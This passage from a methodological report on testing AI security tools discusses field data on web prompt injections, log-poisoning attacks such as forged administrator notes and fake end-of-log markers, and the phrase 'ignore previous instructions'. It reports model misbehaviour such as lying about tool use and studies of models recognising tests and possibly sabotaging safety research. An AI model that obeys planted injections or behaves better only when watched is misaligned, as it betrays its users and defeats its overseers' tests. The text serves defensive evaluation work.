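It is less clear how much the gap means. The items in any collection on one theme, such as recipes, will resemble each other more than they resemble a general mixture of queries. Kaur also gives no figure for how similar the user queries were to each other. If two random user queries also score about 0.06, a benchmark prompt is no further from a typical query than another user's query is. By Kaur's measures of distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries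 (0.014 to 0.020). This is hard to reconcile with Kaur's description of the two benchmarks as partly redundant.

Kaur's own caveat matters more for security. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, but a deployed system also receives requests for misuse and deliberate attacks. A benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. The measured gap therefore doesn't show that AdvBench or HarmBench is unrealistic as a set of attacks. To find out, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks on models. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

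A detector's recall carries over from testing to use if the test attacks resemble real ones, and its false-positive rate carries over if the harmless test cases resemble ordinary use. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts that touch on security, some curated for the purpose and some from external sources. Adding hard negatives (harmless examples easily mistaken for attacks) to the training data of two detectors nearly eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts. But most false alarms remained on the external prompts, which are closer to real traffic, however many hard negatives the researchers added. A developer who tested only on the curated prompts would have concluded that the added training data had fixed the false alarms. The researchers have not yet tried training on harmless examples chosen to match the external prompts.

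### Injections on the open web

Researchers do have some field data on prompt injections. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 on public web pages and servers, most of them in their search of 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some have more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
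| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Redirect the model for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal secrets or the system's instructions | 13 |

The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so one or two site owners can account for a large share of the cases. Ninety-nine percent of the injections are orders to the model to drop its task and do something else. Attacks that make an agent take an unauthorised action, which tests such as LLMail-Inject imitate, are rare. Only 157 injections are attempts to make the system run a command, such as deleting a database.

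Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work. They drew 100 distinct injections at random, gave the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. They read all 5,200 responses to see whether the model had followed the injection instead.

| Models | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
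| Medium open models | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Commercial models | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6 percent). The highest rate was 8 percent, for small models that received the page as plain text. Most of these injections are in parts of a page that people don't see, and converting the page to plain text removes the markup that would show they are hidden. Across all models, the rate was 3.9 percent on plain text and 0.2 percent on the server's raw response. The lower figure is partly misleading because 25.8 percent of the raw-response runs ended in an error, usually because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

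These rates apply to summaries by models that had no tools, so they can't show how often an injection would lead an agent to send an email or make a payment. Some instructions, such as an order not to train on a page, would barely affect a summary even if the model accepted them. The sample also gave each distinct injection equal weight, but an agent browsing the web would meet some far more often than others.

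In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, business promotion, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and several were instructions to delete the user's files. Most looked like the work of individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts security researchers published in 2025.

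They also repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The post doesn't give the counts, and a 32 percent rise in a small number, such as from 25 to 33, could easily be chance. Still, the increase is a reason not to assume that the October 2025 pages that Khodayari and colleagues studied represent the web at later dates.

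### Typical attacks and determined attackers

If most injections on the web are this crude, a benchmark can overstate the danger of the typical one. AgentDojo's injection with the right names hijacked GPT-4o almost half the time, while the commercial models in the web experiment followed 0.6 percent of injections. The rates come from different tasks and different definitions of success, so the size of the gap means little. The AgentDojo injection was also written for a particular user and model, while most web injections address any machine that reads the page. An AgentDojo success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary web page would hijack an agent today.

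The same benchmark can understate what a determined attacker would achieve. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that some of its attacks are several years old and may have worked better on the models of their time, and that attacks tuned to one model don't always work on others. Its rules also exclude from testing any model that helped to create or tune the attacks. This keeps the comparison fair, but no tested system faces an attack optimised against it. A determined attacker would try to optimise attacks against the target system, or would adapt after each failure, as the contestants in LLMail-Inject did.

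Some attackers on the web are already making more effort. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, described a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, hidden and disguised in different ways so that one might get through if the others failed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed reviewer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reports two campaigns found by Zscaler, another security company. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Security companies have an interest in publicising such threats, but these cases show that some injections on the web are more than pranks.

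A security team may need to know about both kinds of attacker. To estimate how many injections an agent will follow in a month of browsing, the team needs test attacks in roughly the proportions found on the web. If the agent can make payments, one skilled attack may do more damage than thousands of injections that ask for random numbers, so including attacks of that quality matters more than matching the proportions.

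### What the web searches miss

Field data are also selective, and how researchers search for attacks partly determines how crude those attacks look. Khodayari and colleagues searched for particular phrases, so a simple filter for the same phrases would catch every attack in their collection, however many it missed elsewhere. They call their count a lower bound and say it may omit injections that are indirect, disguised, in other languages, or hidden in images.

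Google's search also began with well-known phrases, as did one by the security company Forcepoint, described in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. The agreement between these searches is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three were likely to miss the most careful attacks. A careful attacker has good reason to avoid phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Some of the attempts on the scam page, for instance, used invisible characters or look-alike letters to defeat filters that match fixed phrases.

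Where researchers look for attacks affects what they find. Common Crawl consists mostly of static public pages and leaves out sites that require a login or forbid automated visits, including most social media. Khodayari and colleagues also used two services that scan the internet for servers, which added only 3,312 injections but supplied 1,757 of the study's 2,042 hosts. From Common Crawl alone, they would have concluded that far fewer sites were involved.

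An archive may also over-represent injections that stay online for a long time, because a scam that lasts a few days can appear and vanish between two snapshots. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection in that copy. Targeted attacks are even harder to collect, because a site can show its injection only to a particular AI agent and send every other visitor, including Common Crawl, a harmless page.

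Attacks also reach AI systems through channels that a web search doesn't cover. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) cites a study of 196,682 résumés, of which about 1 percent, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden injections. The whole web collection contained 48 injections promoting job candidates. The résumé rate is about 10,000 per million documents, compared with eight pages per million in Common Crawl. The two studies may have counted injections differently, but a gap that large suggests that no single rate applies to every AI system that reads outside text. A company that screens job applicants would learn little about its own risk from the web figure.

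Email is the channel that matters for the developer's assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. One message looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. It also contained hidden text that could make an AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, so the developer can't tell from the article how many of her 500 test attacks should look like such emails.

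## Can recorded use replace or correct made tests?

A developer who doubts that her test prompts resemble real ones could take prompts from past use instead, so she would no longer have to guess how common each kind of request is. OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. A cheaper option is to keep a large made test and correct it with a small sample that people have labelled.

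### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call OpenAI's method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, with personal identifiers removed. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
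2. Give the unfinished conversation to the new model and record its next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Have a grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, mark each answer for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it marks is the predicted rate.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

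For example, a user might have asked the old model for today's exchange rate. If the new model invents a figure and claims to have looked it up, the grader should mark the answer as a lie about tool use.

In this method, the inputs are field data, the new answers are recorded runs, and a model labels the answers. The same grader marks both the simulated and the real answers and makes the same errors on both, so a forecast that matches the graded rate of misbehaviour may still differ from the true rate.

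The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The forecasts therefore apply to consumer chat, not to most business use or coding agents.

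### How good were the forecasts?

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. The team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were thus blind to the outcomes, though the team did not finish them before release. These are some of the results, per 100,000 answers:

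| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. That forecast was 21 times too low, while assuming the same rate as for GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast about three times too low.

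Across three releases, the forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so reusing last year's rates as the forecast would probably give a high correlation too. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. For GPT-5.4, it did so for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. It beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. A company can't use this pattern to decide when to trust the simulation, because it learns which rates changed only after the release.

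The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the six cases Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of its extremism prompts, so the set could not show a change.

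Williams and colleagues present this result as an improvement over traditional evaluations, but Challenging Prompts consists of selected field data, and the forecasting comparison included no hand-authored or synthetic tests. The study compares handcrafted tests with real use only on whether a model can tell if it is being tested.

To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users a second time. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was the software it used to generate the answers, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. Changes in what users asked contributed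 less to the errors.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The conversations are old, but users wrote them, unlike the benchmark prompts that Kaur found to differ from ordinary queries.

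### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will understate how often it misbehaves in use, and adding more test cases won't correct this.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. The traditional evaluations included coding benchmarks, a mathematics exam and tests for scheming, and many had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

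A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The team therefore also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. Such remarks appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of the runs in two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018 percent of real conversations.

The UK government's AI Security Institute used real coding sessions to study the same problem in agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They built their tests on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the tools' replies for the model being tested. To make the tests more realistic, they imitated the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

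For comparison, they used their own institute's sessions with Claude Code. A language model summarised each session as a task, and the test software ran that task again with a simulated user. Both sets had the same tasks, so a model could tell real sessions from simulated ones only by flaws in the simulation. Given one of each, most models were wrong more than half the time. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

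The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. Models often reasoned that the situation was unusually sensitive and so was probably a test. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness and distinguish it from environment-driven awareness, which their software had largely removed. Better simulation can't remove task-driven awareness, because few real sessions offer a chance to sabotage safety research. This awareness would do less harm to the test if models were also given such tasks in real use, since they would then be just as likely to suspect a test there.

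Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident nobody would notice. Their real sessions came from one institute and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a simulation that passes for this work might not pass for office work.

An attack success rate could have the same problem. If an email assistant refuses a planted instruction partly because the inbox looks staged, the test makes the assistant seem safer than it is.

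### What replay leaves out for security tools

Both studies measure how models behave, and neither tests a detector or a red-teaming tool. A developer could run a detector on recorded conversations to estimate its false-positive rate, but ordinary traffic contains few attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an injection, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 20. The developer's estimate of recall would be as uncertain as it was with 20 hand-authored emails, and someone would first have to find the injections.

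OpenAI's exclusions make this harder, because injections are likely to arrive through attached files, the API and the coding agent.

Replay also turns a recorded attack into a fixed test item, because the user's messages stay the same and the attacker can't adapt to the new model's refusals.

Like any test of limited size, a simulation will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. That still wouldn't reveal a danger from a new ability if no old conversation calls for that ability.

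When a new model replays an agent's recorded work, it may take a different step, for which there is no recorded tool reply. Letting it act on live systems instead could cause the harm under study. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the replies. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without these aids. Such simulation might eventually let researchers plant an injection in an otherwise realistic session.

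### Correcting the judge with a small sample

Suppose the developer has recorded 10,200 attacks on her email assistant, which is far too many to read. She has a language model judge all of them, then draws 200 at random and labels those herself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two kinds of label:

estimate = average automatic label on the large set + average of (human label − automatic label) on the small set

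An attack counts as 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Among the 10,000 runs she did not read, the judge counts 1,200 successes, or 12 percent. On her 200 runs, the labels compare as follows:

| | She says success | She says failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says success | 16 | 10 |
| Judge says failure | 1 | 173 |

The judge counted ten failures as successes and missed one success, so its rate on these runs is too high by 9 in 200, or 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12 percent gives an estimate of 7.5 percent.

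The 95 percent interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ 200 + variance of the judge's labels ÷ 10,000)

which is about 3.3 points here. Nearly all of this comes from the 200 labelled runs, so having the judge score another 100,000 would barely help.

The judge's labels can also do harm. Suppose only 1 percent of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90 percent of those but wrongly counts 5 percent of failures. Its errors then vary more than the true outcomes do, and the interval is about 2.2 times as wide as if the developer had ignored the judge. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, avoid this by multiplying the automatic labels in both terms by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate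 is unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. In the developer's example, the best weight is about 0.6:

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval | Hand labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 runs | 12.0% | 11.4–12.6% | Not comparable, because it ignores the judge's errors |
| Her 200 labels alone | 8.5% | 4.6–12.4% | 200 |
| Combined, weight 1 | 7.5% | 4.2–10.8% | About 280 |
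| Combined, weight 0.6 | 7.9% | 5.3–10.5% | About 425 |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval and probably the worst estimate. The combined intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they rely on the bell-curve approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticise for small tests, and the judge erred on only 11 of the 200 runs. The developer would also choose the weight from those same runs.

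On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Boyeau and colleagues matched the precision they would have had with about 50 percent more human labels. Security researchers could often apply the method to labels they already have. *SIRAJ* (2025), which presents a red-teaming tool for agents, reports that people labelled 100 randomly chosen runs and agreed with the automatic judge on 94. That figure isn't enough to apply the correction, because it doesn't show in which direction the judge erred on the other six.

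In *AgentRedBench* (2026), another red-teaming study, two judge models agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92.1 percent of 178 attempts. But in 11 of the 14 disagreements, only the second judge found harm, so its harm rate was 4.5 percentage points higher. Both judges are models, so the comparison can't show which is closer to the truth.

### Why this doesn't make synthetic inputs real

The developer's correction works because her 200 runs are a random sample from the same set of attacks as the other 10,000. If a language model wrote all the attack emails, her estimate of about 8 percent applies only to emails from that model, however many she labels.

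She might hope to fix this by labelling 200 real attacks instead. Suppose 20 percent of the real attacks hijack the assistant, but the judge reports 24 percent, which is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from the judge's 12 percent on the synthetic attacks gives 8 percent, although the true rate for real attacks is 20 percent. The result is wrong because she used the judge's error on real attacks to correct its rate on synthetic ones. She would do better to discard the 10,000 synthetic runs and report the 20 percent.

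The title *AutoEval Done Right: Using Synthetic Data for Model Evaluation* can mislead because Boyeau and colleagues use "synthetic" for machine-made labels. Their inputs are real and come from the same source as the labelled ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues do extend their method to labelled and unlabelled cases from different sources. One version gives more weight to labelled cases of a kind that is more common in the target data than in the labelled data. It requires knowing how much more common each kind is, and every kind has to occur in the labelled data. For real attacks, the developer knows neither how common each kind is nor whether her labelled data includes them all. If it includes no emails in Portuguese, for example, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

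### A check from drone images

Even if synthetic data give the wrong scores, they might still identify the better tool. A study from outside security tested this on software that finds objects in drone photographs. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, compared four systems for spotting debris on roads, using 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. They made the synthetic images by having an image model add debris to real drone footage, and people checked and labelled every result. The table gives each system's F1 score:

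| System | Real images | Synthetic images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | −0.076 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | −0.099 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | −0.124 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | −0.205 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores where the study gives them.)

All four scores fell, but the order stayed the same. To allow for chance, Zhi and colleagues resampled each set of images 10,000 times, and Gemini came first every time on both sets. The order of the other three was less certain. The size of the drop also varied too much between models to convert a synthetic score into a real one by subtracting a fixed amount. Rex-Omni's score fell the most, mainly because its false alarms rose from about 2 to 10 per image.

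Another comparison used four different detectors and a separate set of synthetic images. Every score was higher on the synthetic images than on the real ones, and the ranking changed, with Faster R-CNN falling from first to last. The synthetic images showed other scenes, such as fires and illegal parking, so the changes may not be due to the images being synthetic. Zhi and colleagues also did not calculate how much of the change could be due to chance.

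The size of the leads may explain part of the contrast. Gemini was 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival on real images of road debris, and those 76 images were already enough to show which system was best. In the other comparison, only 2.2 points on a 100-point scale separated all four detectors. Developers most need extra data when systems score this closely, but a small distortion can then change which system ranks first, as may have happened with the agent detectors whose order reversed in new domains.

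## What do published studies disclose about their data?

Published studies deal with the limits of their data in three ways, often in the same paper. Suppose a developer has tested her email assistant only on attacks that a language model wrote. She could just state this limit in her report. She could quantify some of the uncertainty, for example by explaining that no hijacks in 20 attempts still allows a true rate of up to 14 percent. Or she could run attacks from another source and report whether the result changes. In published studies, the abstract sometimes omits limits that are disclosed in the limitations section.

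### Naming a limit

Some security teams use language models to read their logs. Attackers write part of those logs, because a server records the web address they request or the username they try. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether instructions hidden in that text could mislead the model. They used templates to generate 200 log entries per task, added an instruction to each of the 120 malicious entries, and gave the full set to GPT-4o mini. Without defences, a forged note from an administrator made the model label 68 percent of the malicious entries harmless. A fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of "harmless" distorted 96 percent of summaries.

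In their limitations section, Pandey and Bhujang say that they tested one model at one point in time and used no production traffic. They explain that real logging software cuts off and rewrites text, which could weaken an injection or help it. In the abstract, they name the model but don't mention that the logs are synthetic.

The paper also goes beyond this limit when it concludes that plain orders to ignore previous instructions no longer work on current models. Such orders never changed a label in its tests, but the tests covered only GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. Even on that model, the orders distorted up to 15 percent of summaries.

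They measured the effect of simulating the model, but not the effect of using synthetic logs. They wrote a program that imitates a model's reactions, based on published findings about prompt injection, and compared it with GPT-4o mini in all 48 combinations of attack, defence and task. Its predicted success rates were wrong by 22 to 30 percentage points on average, depending on the task. For plain orders against an undefended classifier, it predicted a 92 percent success rate, but the real rate was zero.

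### Putting a number on it

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) presents a tool that sits between users and a web application and blocks requests for other people's data. The tool looks up each record's owner in the application's database and uses a language model only when fixed rules can't determine whether to block a request. To measure how often it blocks legitimate requests, Ndebugre had a program imitate users with different roles on three applications. The tool blocked none of 1,732 requests, and the paper gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.22 percent on the false-positive rate.

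The paper doesn't name the method behind this bound, but the Wilson interval, which Ndebugre uses elsewhere, gives the same figure. When none of n requests fails, the upper end of that interval is:

z² ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 1,732 requests, the upper bound is 3.84 ÷ 1,735.84, or 0.22 percent. The exact two-sided interval would end at 0.21 percent, and the exact one-sided bound is 0.17 percent, so the choice of method makes little difference.

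Whether the requests are independent matters much more. BACGUARD decides 88 to 90 percent of cases by fixed rules, so it will usually treat similar requests alike. If the 1,732 requests amounted to only 50 independent cases, the upper bound would be 7.1 percent.

Ndebugre discloses a similar problem with the attack results. In the main comparison, BACGUARD blocked all 150 attacks, but these were five scenarios, each run 30 times. Ndebugre reports an interval of 98 to 100 percent and warns that it shows consistency across repeats, not generalisation. If each scenario were counted once, the Wilson interval for five out of five would start at 57 percent. In the abstract, Ndebugre claims that BACGUARD blocks all tested attacks with a false-positive rate below 0.7 percent, without mentioning the five scenarios or the scripted traffic.

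Scripted traffic is most likely to leave out unusual but legitimate requests, and Ndebugre acknowledges that finding these would take production traffic. Requests for shared records are one example. A rule that lets only owners open a record would pass any test in which users open only their own. On synthetic cases that included sharing, such a rule blocked three of five legitimate requests. It also wrongly blocked a project member in Kanboard, a real project-management application. BACGUARD's rule, which also checks who shares a record, blocked none of these requests.

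### Testing it with other data

Ndebugre also tested BACGUARD with an automated Chromium browser. The tool blocked none of the browser's requests, but the browser used endpoints (addresses within an application) that were missing from the synthetic set. The bound of 0.22 percent therefore applies only to the kinds of request in the synthetic set. The browser session contained 40 requests, so on its own it is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 9 percent. Because a program controlled the browser, the test added real client software but no real users.

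Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested a detector for AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. They built 12 simple agents, most of which contacted a real AI service with an invalid key and ran harmless commands. They also included nine harmless workloads, three of which were the same programs as the agents but connected to a non-AI service. The detector found every agent in at least three of five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. The 95 percent interval for its recall is 74 to 100 percent.

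Canale and Soulis twice corrected the detector after seeing it fail on some of their test cases. One version flagged a harmless workload, and the next missed four agents whose AI providers share network addresses with other services. They say these five cases are no longer a fair test. Without them, the detector found all eight agents, and the confidence interval for the detection rate starts at 63 percent. The abstract mentions that the test was small and used a single computer, but it doesn't mention the corrections.

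In Canale and Soulis's main test, the detector scanned each agent within seconds of its start, but in normal use it scans once an hour. To test the effect of this difference, they took an agent that connects to its AI service only now and then, and scanned it at 40 random moments while it was running. The detector found it in 15 of those scans (38 percent), though the same agent counts as detected in the main result. This experiment still used a synthetic agent on the first author's workstation, and they propose a field study as the next step.

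### Auditing every decision

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, went much further and audited each of their own tool's decisions. The tool, CASCADE, checks text before it reaches a system that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. It looks for suspicious patterns, compares the text with known examples and can also use a local language model. The test set contains 3,479 malicious records and 1,521 harmless ones.

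Two public collections supplied 450 records each, and an index of MCP tools supplied 133 harmless descriptions. Other records carry the names of well-known security catalogues because the researchers wrote them using the catalogues' category names. The researchers made 3,281 records, about two-thirds of the test set, by placing a text in one of five fixed wrappers that imitate tool calls. They hadn't kept the script, but by comparing texts they found the original for almost 99 percent of the wrapped records. After grouping each original with its copies, they concluded that the 5,000 records represent at most 1,286 independent cases.

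The wrappers also revealed the labels, because four appeared only on attacks and contained phrases such as "hidden instruction", and the fifth appeared only on harmless text. A rule that checked only the wrapper caught 72.8 percent of all attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's stand-alone rule engine, with 93 patterns, caught 61.1 percent and wrongly flagged 6.1 percent of harmless records.

Because many texts appear both with and without a wrapper, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could measure how much the wrapper changed CASCADE's decisions. CASCADE flagged 86.0 percent of malicious texts on their own and 98.0 percent of the same texts in a wrapper. For harmless texts, the wrapper lowered the share flagged from 21.2 to 3.2 percent. On the whole test set, recall was 94.8 percent and the false-positive rate was 11.7 percent, compared with 85.8 and 21.1 percent on the 1,255 distinct texts without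 wrappers.

Many test records also appear among the examples that CASCADE uses for comparison. Removing these records barely changed the overall scores, and the researchers concluded in an earlier version of the paper that the overlap did no harm. But CASCADE caught 92.4 percent of the unwrapped attacks it had as examples and 83.2 percent of the other unwrapped attacks. This difference was not visible in the overall scores because most of the shared records were unwrapped, and unwrapped records were the hardest to classify.

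All these scores are probably higher than they would be on new data, because the researchers developed CASCADE and chose its thresholds using the same test set. They say so in the limitations section but not in the abstract.

### What counts as a detection?

CASCADE can allow a text, block it or send it to a person for review. To calculate recall and a false-positive rate, someone has to decide whether a review counts as a detection. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report the results both ways:

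| Version of CASCADE | What counts as a detection | Recall | False-positive rate | Traffic sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the language model | Review or block | 94.8% | 11.7% | 68.5% |
| Without the language model | Block only | 0.8% | 1.5% | 68.5% |
| With the language model | Review or block | 94.8% | 11.7% | 38.6% |
| With the language model | Block only | 42.3% | 4.7% | 38.6% |

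A developer could truthfully advertise 94.8 percent recall or a 1.5 percent false-positive rate for the same version, even though it blocks almost no attacks by itself and sends more than two-thirds of all traffic to a person for review. If reviews count as detections, the two versions have identical scores, although one needs far more staff.

Even the 1.5 percent is weak evidence of how well CASCADE recognises attacks, because all 23 false blocks came from one component that was meant to check the output of tools for leaked passwords. The software ran it on the first 100 characters of the input instead, and it blocked a question about resetting a forgotten password.

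### What could anyone reproduce?

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş published the test set, CASCADE's decision on every record, and scripts that recalculate the counts and percentages. Readers can therefore check the scores without running CASCADE. Running it again might produce different decisions. Its blocking threshold was different while the software warmed up, so it blocked 12 malicious texts early in the run and sent identical copies for review later. The language model also gave inconsistent verdicts in 23 of 360 groups of identical texts, even with its temperature set to zero.

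The settings were hard to establish too. The released code contains four possible values for the review threshold (0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49), and the researchers inferred from the scores which one CASCADE had used. The program lowers certain scores to exactly 0.05 below the threshold and raises certain others to exactly 0.02 below it. The researchers found 158 records at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34, which points to 0.36, although the deployment files give 0.42. Nobody can recover the blocking threshold from the published records, because CASCADE didn't save the score it used for that decision.

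In the first version of the paper, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reported the rule engine's results as those of the whole system. They corrected this in the second version, but stated there that the output check had blocked nothing. They found its 27 blocks, 23 of them false, only by comparing individual decisions. Researchers can describe their own tests wrongly in good faith, and publishing the individual decisions gives other people a chance to notice.

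For comparison, they read papers on six other MCP defences: MCPShield, MCP Guardian, MindGuard, MCP-Guard, a set of security controls from Siameh and colleagues, and a combination of measures from Jamshidi and colleagues.

| Defence | Tested on | Reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Siameh and colleagues | 15 MCP servers | None for the defence |
| MCPShield | 76 malicious servers, with six models | 2.4–29.4%, depending on the model |
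| MCP Guardian | Scenarios on one server | None |
| MindGuard | A public set of attacks, plus harmless cases | 0.9% at the chosen threshold, 0.5–38.9% across thresholds |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | More than 1,800 synthetic runs | 3–10% by model, 21.6% with all measures on |
| MCP-Guard | 5,258 of 70,448 generated records | None |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the defences, because each team used its own data and its own definition of a detection. Abstracts can also mislead. Siameh and colleagues claim in their abstract a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94 percent, but the average reductions in their results are between 37 and 51 percent.

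### When the test set is private

An outside audit as detailed as CASCADE's would need access to the data. Lakera, a security company with its own prompt-injection detector, publishes a benchmark called PINT (Prompt Injection Test) but keeps the test inputs private. Other developers therefore can't train their detectors on the inputs, but outsiders also can't check the labels, count near-duplicates or look for giveaway wrappers.

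Lakera wrote PINT, and its own detector is among the products that PINT compares. Even if Lakera never trains its detector on the test inputs, it decides what counts as an attack in both the product and the test. A good score for a competitor would therefore be more convincing than the same score for Lakera. A company in this position could keep its inputs private and still let an independent auditor check the labels and run a few crude detectors, such as one that reads only the wrappers.

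### Eleven evaluations of agent detectors

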